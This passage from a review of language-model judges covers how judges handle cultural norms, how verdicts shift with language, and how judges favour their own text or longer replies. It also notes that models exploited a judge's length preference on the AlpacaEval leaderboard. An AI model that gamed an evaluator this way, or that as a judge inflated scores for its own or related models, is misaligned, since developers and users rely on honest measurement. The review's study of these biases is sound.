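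Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling advise caution about this link with development. Developed societies tended to have norms closer to the world average and ratings that varied more across scenarios, and both features went with smaller errors. When the researchers controlled for these features, most of the link disappeared, and for two of the models all of it did. The models may do better where norms are typical, whether the country is rich or poor. The data can't fully settle this, because development and the spread of ratings are strongly correlated (0.71). Either way, the models' errors tend to be larger in societies with unusual norms.

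### Scoring replies when the norm is in the prompt

Knowing a norm is a different task from scoring a reply by it. Two projects have tested judges on scoring, and both gave the judge the norm in writing.

In *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026), ten models explained whether a behaviour was acceptable in a particular community. GPT-5 then graded the explanations on whether they covered the whole norm, recognised what applied to a specific subgroup, understood the meaning of cultural symbols, and connected the person, the situation and the norm. Three trained annotators graded 400 of the same responses. GPT-5's grades correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81, depending on the criterion. GPT-5 and the annotators agreed on whether a response was correct overall with a kappa of 0.79, close to the 0.82 among the annotators.

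GPT-5, the judge, disagreed strongly with the annotators on 78 of the 400 responses. Of these disagreements, 38% involved fine distinctions between subgroups, such as a custom specific to one ethnic or religious community within a country. Another 32% involved conflicting norms, where GPT-5 misjudged which took priority, and 24% involved confusion between length and coherence. The annotators also found subgroup distinctions hard, and agreed with each other least on that quality.

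The two judges in *The Culture Within*, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, had the simpler job of deciding whether a model's advice was aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with a documented cultural norm. In one record, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model advises the host what to do. The norm is that people don't open gifts immediately. The judges' kappas with human annotators were 0.72 and 0.73.

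These judges were stricter than people. Annotators agreed with 96% of the "aligned" labels, so most of the disagreement came from replies that the annotators accepted and the judges marked down. Judges of empathy, by contrast, scored replies too generously, possibly because a warm tone is easy to find in almost any chatbot's reply, while a judge checking a reply against a written norm can find something specific missing. The check covered only 65 different replies, so the exact figures are uncertain. The two judges agreed with each other (kappa 0.88) more closely than either did with people, which fits the pattern of shared errors.

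Both projects gave the judges a written norm to compare replies against. The results show that judges can make this comparison, but not that they would have known the norm without help. The results also depend on the norm being right.

Arif and colleagues also gave the three advice-giving models false norms, such as the claim that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The share of replies that fitted the real norm fell by 32 to 47 percentage points. The models still encoded the real norms. Blocking the false statement inside Llama-3.1-8B as it answered raised the share from 18% to 58%, about the same as when no norm was stated. These models were giving advice, not judging it, but a judge whose rubric contains a stereotype or an outdated custom could well fail in the same way.

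### Scoring replies without a stated norm

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test. Nineteen people from five African communities scored 199 short illustrated stories written by seven models, each about managing diabetes in everyday life in the rater's own community. They rated each story from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted their community, including details such as forms of address, family roles and etiquette as well as food and places. Five judges, including GPT-5.5, used the same rubric and the same list of things to look for, but were not given the community's norms or sample scores.

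The results depended heavily on the community, and no judge did well in all five. For stories about the Luo of western Kenya, the judges' scores correlated with the raters' at 0.82 to 0.89, and for the Hausa of northern Nigeria at 0.67 to 0.80. For the AmaXhosa of South Africa, no judge's scores had a statistically significant correlation with the raters' after correction for multiple tests. For the Xichangana stories, set in Mozambique, the judges scored 35 to 45 points higher than the community's own raters.

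Each community had only about 40 stories and a handful of raters, so some of this unevenness may be chance. A correlation could also be low because the stories were similar in quality. Neither explains the Xichangana results, where judge scores were higher than those of local raters. A developer who validated a judge on Luo stories and then used it in Mozambique would have approved stories that local people found badly wrong.

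Judges can also disagree about the cultural slant of a reply. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 score 840 pieces of advice on a scale from individualist to collectivist. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.575. The paper cites this as support for the scores, but it also means that one judge's scores account for only a third of the variation in the other's. On the study's other scales, such as deference to authority, Llama scored nearly every reply close to neutral.

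Older language-model judges may have penalised unfamiliar ways of speaking. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored anonymised transcripts of job interviews from India and the United Kingdom. Both models scored the Indian transcripts lower on hireability, storytelling and the positive impression the speaker made. But the transcripts came from different people giving different answers, so the gap alone doesn't prove bias.

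Another approach has people from the culture decide what is appropriate and uses models only to compare a chatbot's advice with theirs. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,023 personal dilemmas from a long-running Danish radio programme on which three guests advise listeners. One model lists the actions that a chatbot recommends or discourages, and another checks which of them match the guests' advice. The guests are mostly public figures on an entertainment programme, so their advice may be more cautious, or more amusing, than the advice most Danes would give.

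### The same text in two languages

If a judge scores only quality, translating the text shouldn't change its verdict. Yin (2026) tested this in *Does the Judge Prefer English?* with 419 pairs of answers in which one followed the user's instructions better. Four judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared each pair in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Switching languages changed 10.7% to 14.4% of verdicts. Every judge was most accurate in English, by modest margins. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese, and DeepSeek's fell from 90.5% to 87.8%.

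When the judges compared an English answer with its own Chinese translation, they usually called a tie and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so they didn't simply prefer English. Some of the changed verdicts may reflect flaws in the model-produced translations, but leaving out the most suspicious ones made little difference. The test covers instruction following, where one answer is objectively better. The effect could be larger for soft values, where verdicts have less objective basis.

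Moral verdicts are closer to soft values. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave models 847 personal conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection, and asked whether the narrator had behaved badly. Most of the 13 models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. Nine models also completed mixed versions, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning. The maximum share of verdicts that changed with the language ranged from 16% to 37%, depending on the model.

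On the Reddit conflicts, changing the language a model reasoned in shifted the share of narrators it blamed by an average of 7.2 percentage points, about twice the 3.5-point shift from changing the language of the story. A developer who translates only the text to be judged, and has the judge reason in English throughout, may therefore avoid part of the problem. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect of the reasoning language but did not remove it.

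The models' moral priorities stayed much the same in both languages. Mainly the severity of their verdicts changed, which resembles score inflation. It's unclear which language gave the better verdicts. The human verdicts came from Reddit users for one collection and from the Chinese benchmark's annotations for the other, so there was no way to check whether Chinese readers would also have been more lenient about the same story. Bilingual people's moral judgments also shift with language.

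Nearly all the models in this study blamed narrators less often than people did. *SOCIALGAZE* (Vijjini, Menon and colleagues, 2024) had found the reverse for GPT-3.5, which blamed the narrator in 51% of Reddit conflicts, compared with 16% for the community. Leniency evidently varies by model and sample, so a correction worked out for one judge may be wrong for its successor.

Li, Kang and De Bie also used five models to rate the stories. The models scored how strongly each story involved care, loyalty, purity and other moral concerns, from −2 to 2, and the researchers took the median. Two people checked 40 cases, many of them difficult. The median was within one point of the human ratings on 78% to 93% of items. That is a loose standard, because a rater who always answered 0 would be within one point of every rating except −2 and 2. Agreement was weakest on purity, where kappa ranged from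 −0.05 to 0.62 depending on the annotator. Recognising a concern with purity in someone's story is a different skill from knowing which countries disapprove of public kissing. The result is therefore compatible with models knowing most about cultural differences over vulgarity, a concern that psychologists link to purity.

No published test seems to keep an empathetic or polite reply the same and change only the user's stated culture. The survey results suggest that if a judge were told the user was Japanese or Nigerian, it would probably adjust its score too little, and for ordinary behaviour it might often adjust in the wrong direction.

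## Do judges favour text written by themselves or by similar models?

Some judges favour their own text, though usually by less than early measurements suggested, and others underrate it. Self-preference is the gap between the score a judge gives its own text and the score that text deserves. There is no known correct score for a consoling message, so much of the research has been about finding a substitute. Most of those studies used general questions, code or translation. Only Yao and colleagues seem to have measured self-preference on empathy, and most of what they found has a simpler explanation.

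### Why a high self-score proves little

Suppose a judge gives its own replies an average of 4.5 out of 5 and a rival's replies 4.0. The table shows three sets of ratings that humans could have given the same replies.

| Human average, judge's own replies | Human average, rival's replies | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.0 | The judge's replies are better |
| 4.0 | 3.5 | The judge is half a point too generous to everyone |
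| 4.0 | 4.0 | The judge favours its own replies by half a point |

The judge's scores are the same in every row. Human ratings of the judge's own replies would rule out the first explanation, but human ratings of both sets are needed to tell whether the judge favours its own replies or scores all replies generously.

A judge that scores a model's empathic reply above a person's may be agreeing with human readers, who often like what models write. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), human raters scored replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Replies by people with a background in psychology averaged 3.71, and replies by three language models averaged 4.14 to 4.20.

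### GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on bad news

In Yao and colleagues' bad-news test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote half of the 312 speeches, and both models scored all of them. These are the average scores for affective empathy, on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Judge | GPT-4o's speeches | Claude's speeches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.68 | 2.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.34 | 2.08 |

GPT-4o rated its own speeches 0.333 points warmer than Claude's, and Claude rated its own 0.256 points less warm than GPT-4o's. The two differences are similar in size and both favour GPT-4o's speeches, as one would expect if those speeches really were warmer. Yao and colleagues instead describe the result as GPT-4o inflating its own scores and Claude deflating its own. GPT-4o gave both sets of speeches higher scores than Claude did. After allowing for the quality of the speeches and the generosity of the judges,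 the remaining self-preference is 0.333 − 0.256, or about 0.08 points for the two judges combined.

For cognitive empathy, by contrast, each judge scored its own speeches higher than the other's, GPT-4o by 0.03 points, which could be chance, and Claude by 0.11. The combined self-preference is about 0.14 points, nearly twice the figure for affective empathy. The clearest sign of self-preference in these data is therefore in Claude's scores for cognitive empathy, where Yao and colleagues call the bias minimal.

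Four members of the research team also rated 40 of GPT-4o's speeches, ten each for African women, African men, European women and European men, all with no more than a high-school education. GPT-4o scored these speeches significantly higher than the human raters did in all four groups, on both kinds of empathy. Claude's scores did not differ significantly from the human ratings in any group.

GPT-4o scored its own speeches too high by these raters' standards, but nobody on the team rated Claude's speeches, so this doesn't show whether GPT-4o favoured its own. It is plausibly a generous rater in general, since it also inflated empathy in Badawi and colleagues' comparison, which excluded its own replies. The human ratings may also have been low because the raters saw the instructions given to the model and so knew that a model had written the speeches. People tend to give lower empathy ratings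 to replies labelled as AI.

Claude may agree with the human raters less than it appears to. Its scores were close to theirs on affective empathy but higher in every group on cognitive empathy, and a test on ten speeches can easily miss a moderate difference. The raters also disagreed with each other. Two of the four rated the same 20 speeches. One averaged 2.35 for affective empathy and 2.65 for cognitive empathy, while the other averaged 2.75 and 2.25. Both gaps are 0.4 points, which is larger than the 0.33 points that Yao and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's bias.

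The two judges also disagreed about which speeches were the most empathetic. The correlation between their scores for affective empathy was 0.46 for Claude's speeches and 0.28 for GPT-4o's. For cognitive empathy in GPT-4o's speeches, the correlation was about zero, partly because nearly every score was a 2 or a 3. A hospital trying to find the least empathetic speeches would therefore get a different list from each judge.

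The human raters found GPT-4o's speeches to female African patients lower in affective empathy than its speeches to female European patients (p = 0.029). Both judges' scores were also lower for the African patients, but neither difference was significant (Claude's came close, at p = 0.075). Yao and colleagues conclude that judges have limited sensitivity to such bias, but the evidence for this is weak with ten speeches per group, and the result is a good reason to run a larger test.

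### Comparing a judge with a gold standard

Studies of general tasks have tried harder to separate bias from quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, start from the Bradley–Terry model of choices between two replies and add a bonus, b, that a judge gives its own. If d is the reply's true lead in quality and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), then

self-preference = average of [σ(d + b) − σ(d)]

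When the two replies are equally good, d is 0 and a fair judge picks its own reply half the time. A judge with a bonus of 0.5 for its own reply picks it 62% of the time, a self-preference of 12 percentage points.

Since nobody can observe d, Chen and colleagues used the majority verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the gold standard. This correction can reverse a conclusion. The gold standard chose Qwen2.5-72B's answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B in 54.5% of comparisons. Qwen chose its own in 52.3%, so it showed no self-preference by this measure, although comparing it with Llama, which chose Qwen's answers in 50% of the same pairs, would have suggested some. The gold standard matched human choices on only 74 of 100 pairs.

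Small models scored far higher than large ones on this measure of self-preference, but a weak judge can get a high score just by guessing. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will pick its own about half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of comparisons, guessing alone produces 42 points of apparent self-preference.

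### The sanity check

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for such guessing. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer anyway. Then they repeated the test, replacing the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the reference. A judge that is merely confused by the question should make the mistake equally often both times, so they count as self-preference only how much more likely the judge is to vote for its own losing answer than for the other model's.

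Llama 3.1 8B gave its own losing answers to general instructions an average probability of 39%, compared with about 32% for other models' losing answers, a difference of only 7 points. Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some judges had the opposite bias. GPT-4 was about 20 points less likely to vote for its own losing news summaries than for other models' losing ones.

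These results fit an earlier finding from tasks with checkable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that much of strong models' preference for their own answers was justified, and that the harmful part persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

The control removed less of the bias where answers were less clear-cut: about 99% on a set of mathematics problems, 79% on general instructions and 68% on questions about truthfulness. More self-preference might therefore remain in judgements of empathy, where answers are even less clear-cut. But on the open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues relied on other models to decide which answer was worse, and that answer could be slightly or much worse. Most of their judges were open models from 2024, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

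### Newer judges and yes-or-no criteria

The bias can be large in newer models. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave 12 judges lists of yes-or-no criteria for grading answers. They measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

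On programming problems, where running the code shows whether it works, GPT-5's ratio was 20. A strong model's failures may be subtler and so harder to catch, which would raise the ratio even without bias. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared only programs that judges had found about equally hard to assess. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands. In the easiest band, GPT-5 made no such mistakes about its own code.

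The most relevant test for soft values used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with human-written criteria, some of which cover tone and communication. GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 1.54, or 1.38 when compared only with models of similar quality. After accounting for its general leniency, it scored itself about 4 points out of 100 too high, which could change its rank among leading models. Self-preference was more likely on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

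Other judges behaved differently on the same conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.93, close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance. Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, so it was harder on its own answers. The verdicts treated as correct came from a majority vote of five models, so a preference shared by most of those models would count as correct.

### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether models favour their own answers over others of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 general requests. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, with the pair shown in both orders. The measure of bias is how often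 a model picked its own answer in both orders, minus how often it picked a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed little bias either way. Judges that were good at spotting the better of two clearly unequal answers could still be biased. The study also breaks the bias down by task type, but its two tables of those results contradict each other, so only the overall figures are usable.

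Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias in four of the models that favoured themselves. The judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of giving an overall score, and the majority of the five choices decided the winner. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the reduction for the other three must have been much smaller on average. None of the five qualities is social or emotional, though a similar prompt could have the judge choose separately on validation, warmth and unwanted advice.

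Asking a judge to reason first is a less dependable remedy. It reduced harmful self-preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not make GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 fairer.

### Telling a judge who wrote the text

Judges also react to authorship labels in the prompt. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a task with no model-written prose. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences, and all ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the sentences were fixed, judges could not recognise a model by its writing style.

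Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers then adjusted for how good the selections were and how strict the judges were. They also left out two judges that used two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each quality. The average self-preference after these changes was 0.003 points. With those two judges included it was 0.18 points, although a more flexible analysis of all ten found no significant effect.

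The bias returned when Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's, and the true author made no significant difference. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's.

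The effect was smaller and less uniform for full research proposals. The label "your own" raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1. Nobody seems to have tested these labels on empathy or politeness. Most judge prompts don't name the author, so this bias is easy to avoid, except in systems that ask a model to criticise and improve its own draft.

### Why might a judge favour its own text?

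One proposed cause is self-recognition. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues reported that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Pombal and colleagues found a similar link when they asked nine open models whether each answer was their own. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own answers that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. The labelling experiment fits this account, because it shows that labelling a text as the judge's own can be enough to change its score. However, these links don't prove that recognition causes the preference, since the answers a model recognises may differ in other ways.

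Another proposed explanation is that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next word, as it usually can in its own writing. If familiarity were the whole cause, self-preference should disappear when a judge's own answers are compared with equally predictable ones from other models. Pombal and colleagues made that comparison for the most predictable quarter of answers. The ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems, but it was 1.03 on HealthBench, where hardly any self-preference remained to be explained.

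Style still affects self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting removes familiar phrasing and also hides clues to who wrote the text, and either effect could explain the drop. The method would be hard to use for empathy, because wording is much of what a judge should rate. Two condolence messages rewritten in the same style might no longer differ in warmth.

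Judges could also favour other models that share their training data. GPT-5 wrongly passed HealthBench answers from its relative gpt-oss-120B 1.37 times as often as answers from unrelated models. The smallest Gemma 3 model favoured its relatives slightly more than itself. Companies also train new models on text that older models wrote, and Pombal and colleagues cite work in which judges favoured models trained on the judges' own output. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) therefore recommends reserving one family of models for judging, but warns that the bias may persist even then if training data overlap.

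Chen and colleagues tested the effect of shared data by training a Llama and a Qwen model on the same 200,000 conversations. When the two models judged each other's answers, their self-preferences were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their makers had trained separately. This reduction is an improvement only if the models' shared preferences match those of people. Two judges that have learned to favour the same stock phrases of sympathy will show little self-preference when compared with each other, but both may still score those phrases higher than a distressed reader would.

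Testing whether judges favour their own text when rating empathy therefore needs human ratings of every model's replies, from people who don't know which model wrote them. Yao and colleagues have both judges' scores for both models' speeches, and human ratings for some of GPT-4o's. Blind human ratings of speeches from both models would show whether GPT-4o favours its own speeches or scores both models' speeches generously.

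## Do judges reward length and supportive wording?

Judges tend to give longer text higher scores, but people often do too. No study has cleanly separated the effect of real care from that of length in supportive replies. The best evidence of verbosity bias (scoring text higher just because it is longer) comes from general questions. For empathy there are only a few correlations, and some suggest that length influences people as much as judges. Stock phrases of comfort raise a similar problem, because people reading a single reply usually like them too.

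### Padding an answer and padding a condolence

Researchers can change the length of a factual answer without improving its content. *BabelJudge* (2026) adds copies of an answer's own sentences to the end. This makes the answer strictly worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) changes an answer's length or tone but keeps its factual content. Human readers saw no measurable difference in quality between the versions, so any change in the judge's score counts as bias.

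That reasoning doesn't carry over to a message of condolence, where tone, and perhaps length, is part of what the judge should score. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues suggest that people may read a longer message as a sign of effort or concern. Four careful sentences about someone's father usually take more thought than "Sorry for your loss", and that thought is part of what comforts the recipient. If a rubric includes how much effort the writer seems to have made, length is legitimate evidence.

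Other rubrics have criteria that longer replies can meet more easily. The judge's rubric in *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) covers whether a reply acknowledges feelings, reflects the person's experience accurately, stays respectful, conveys warmth and keeps appropriate boundaries. A one-line reply can hardly do all of this, so even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would tend to score longer replies higher.

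### How judges respond to length

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, a study of 25 models, Juan Manuel Contreras compared how judges and people perceive length. Each of the 25 models answered 20 prompts five times, producing 2,500 replies. The prompts ranged from how many litter boxes two cats need to how a parent could identify pills found in a teenager's backpack. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies, each skipping those from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies. On one item, raters indicated how far they agreed that the AI had provided more information than the user requested.

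Across the 25 models, the judges' average ratings on this item, which measures whether a reply contains more than the user asked for, correlated with average word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras treats this as verbosity bias, but it doesn't show that judges prefer long replies, because agreeing with the item is closer to a criticism than a reward.

The gap between judges and people may also be smaller than it looks, because random error in the human ratings weakens their correlation with length. The human averages were based on a median of only 37 ratings per model, and their reliability for verbosity was 0.31, where 1 would mean no random error. The standard correction divides the correlation of 0.44 by the square root of the reliability, which gives about 0.79. This figure is rough, but it suggests that people's verbosity ratings may follow length nearly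 as closely as the judges' do.

Ratings of responsiveness come closer to testing what judges prefer, because responding to the user's specific situation is a good quality in a reply. Across individual replies, responsiveness ratings correlated with word count at 0.13 for the judges and 0.23 for people. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the judges rated many more replies, but there is no sign here that judges reward length more than people do.

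*Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) gives one estimate of how length relates to empathy scores. GPT-4o rated short replies written by Gemma-2-9b, a small Google model, for cognitive empathy on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional word was associated with a score 0.0067 points higher, or about 0.2 points for 30 words. This is a correlation, and the longer replies may have scored higher because they showed more understanding.

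Judges can also confuse length with other qualities. In Vo and Koyejo's test of cultural reasoning, GPT-5 sometimes confused it with coherence. Telling a judge to ignore length may only partly help. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had this instruction when they compared whole interviews. They slightly favoured shorter interviews, but more strongly favoured interviews with longer individual utterances.

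### Do people prefer longer replies too?

Sometimes they do. For *EmPO* (2024), people rated short empathetic replies from several models. One untrained baseline's replies averaged 152 characters, compared with 65 for the reference replies, and the extra length influenced the ratings even though the researchers had tried to design the survey to prevent this. They then added a version of the baseline told to write shorter replies, which averaged 75 characters. Only some of the human ratings of empathy were related to length.

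Suh and colleagues, however, found that reply length had no significant effect on empathy ratings from people who were actually talking to a chatbot, either for single turns or for whole conversations. Their chatbots' replies averaged about 1,370 characters. The results may differ because adding a sentence makes a very short reply seem much more caring but does little for a long one, or because recipients care less about length than outside raters do. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

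Length also can't explain why people rated AI replies above human ones for empathy in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study. The human writers averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo and well above Llama 3.1 (147) and Qwen2.5 (166), but all three models scored higher.

Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings will reveal that it favours length if the human raters don't share that preference. If they do, the judge can match their ratings perfectly and still rate long replies higher than the people who receive them would. A closer match won't fix this, because the human ratings used as the standard have the same bias.

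A judge and people can also share a preference for longer replies but stop agreeing as replies get longer still. The developers of AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots, at first left length uncorrected because people had shown similar preferences on the answers they studied. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that once the test became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. The same could happen with an empathy judge if a model being trained learned to write replies longer than any that people had rated.

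### Stock phrases of support

AI replies to distressed people follow a pattern. Gueorguieva and colleagues divided replies into ten "tactics", such as validating feelings, paraphrasing and giving advice, and looked for common sequences. A typical AI reply, which may open with "I'm so sorry to hear that", paraphrases the person's situation and validates their feelings. It then gives advice and information, mixed with more paraphrasing and encouragement. In the first of two collections, this pattern matched 83% to 90% of AI replies and 40% of replies by people with a background in psychology. In the second, it matched 60% to 83% of AI replies and 6% of popular human comments on Reddit.

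Human raters also seem to like this kind of wording. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024) used a statistical model to predict people's empathy ratings from the words in each reply. The model gave the most weight to emojis and to apologies such as "really sorry", although the broken heart was the only emoji with a statistically significant effect. Neither study tested whether adding or removing the phrases changed the ratings, so they don't prove that the phrases themselves raised the scores.

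The appeal of supportive wording can wear off over a conversation. Participants in *MATE* (2025) complained that GPT-4o validated whatever they said without engaging with the details, and one described it as "picking keywords from what I said". Each reply contained acknowledgement, validation or reflection and looked acceptable alone, so the problem appeared only with repetition. Users in *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) also found that repeated, similar responses lacked genuine empathy. Neither a model judge nor a human rater can detect this repetition from a single reply.

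Judges may overvalue such phrases, much as GPT-5-mini gave hedges too much credit as politeness. No published experiment seems to have tested this with language-model judges by varying the phrases in supportive replies while keeping the rest of each reply the same. The benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) comes close in method. It tests whether judges prefer replies that agree with or flatter the user regardless of accuracy, and limits differences in length so that they don't drive the result. But accuracy is a poor guide to whether a reply should accept someone's feelings, which a grieving person may need.

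Jisun's experiments provide indirect evidence. One strengthened a pattern in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, that was associated with emotionally warm replies. GPT-4o's score for affective empathy rose by 0.66 points out of 7 from the weakest to the strongest setting, but a second judge's scores did not confirm the rise. Six volunteers compared eight pairs of ordinary and strengthened replies, choosing the ordinary reply 16 times and the strengthened one 13 times, and calling the pair equal 19 times.

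GPT-4o may therefore have rewarded emotional wording that people didn't experience as warmer. But the volunteers were also close to chance on pairs that Jisun had written to differ clearly in warmth, so their judgments are inconclusive. The strengthened replies may have differed in content as well as wording.

The same paper also has a better design. Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies with identical sympathetic openings and endings. In the middle, one reply named the person's particular experience, and the other gave a generic acknowledgement. A small trained classifier gave the specific reply a higher score for understanding in 11 of the 16 pairs, which could easily be chance. Having language-model judges and the people being comforted rate such pairs would show whether a judge can recognise specific understanding when the stock phrases are the same.

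### Do judges share models' idea of a good assistant?

Judges may also favour a general manner of replying that can't be identified from a list of phrases. The 25 models in Contreras's study described their own behaviour by answering each of 300 questionnaire items 30 times. Their self-descriptions on responsiveness, which covered adapting to users and engaging with them, correlated at 0.53 with judges' ratings of their replies but at only 0.18 with people's ratings, although people and judges agreed fairly well (0.59).

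Length and formatting don't explain this result. After Contreras controlled for word count, formatting marks and exclamation marks, the correlations were 0.67 for the judges and 0.30 for people. Contreras suggests that the models and the judges may have learned the same helpful-assistant style in training. If so, correcting for length wouldn't remove the judges' preference for that style, and agreement among several judges wouldn't reveal it.

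Contreras acknowledges that the evidence is only suggestive. The study included just 25 models, several from the same developers, and confirming even a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was barely significant (p = 0.042) in a single test, without a correction for the five qualities studied. The data also can't rule out that the self-descriptions, the judges' ratings and people's ratings all reflect one underlying quality, measured with different amounts of error.

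### The arithmetic of length control

The best-known correction for length comes from Dubois and colleagues. In AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Dubois and colleagues estimate the probability that the model wins a comparison as

P(win) = σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

where σ, as in the formula for self-preference, turns any number into a probability. The three terms represent

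- the model's general advantage over the baseline, θₘ − θ_b;
- the effect of length, in which ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the effect;
- the difficulty of the instruction, γₓ, which can affect the two models differently.

The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so adding words to an answer that is already much longer makes little difference. To control for length, Dubois and colleagues fit the equation to the judge's verdicts, set ΔL to zero and recalculate the win rate.

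Suppose the first and third terms add up to 0.2, φ is 1 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the probability of winning is σ(0.96), or 72%. Removing the length term lowers it by 17 percentage points to σ(0.2), or 55%.

Dubois and colleagues checked the method by asking GPT-4 Turbo to be brief or detailed and comparing the results with its own ordinary answers.

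| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be as concise as possible | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| No instruction about length | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

Correcting for length removed most of the advantage of wordy answers and raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's model ranking and a ranking based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that, for general questions, the judge probably rewarded length more than people did.

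But the equation estimates how the judge's verdicts change with length without explaining why. In the following invented example, the judge has no verbosity bias. It gives each reply 3 points, plus 0.2 for every sentence that responds to something specific the person said. Each reply has 40 words of greeting and sympathy, and each specific sentence adds 20 words.

| Specific sentences | Words | Judge's score | Score adjusted to 60 words |
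|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 80 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

In a simple regression, the score rises by 0.01 points per word. Subtracting that amount for every word above 60 gives the three replies equal scores, which removes all the credit for real attention. The regression could separate attention from length only if some replies were long but inattentive or short but attentive.

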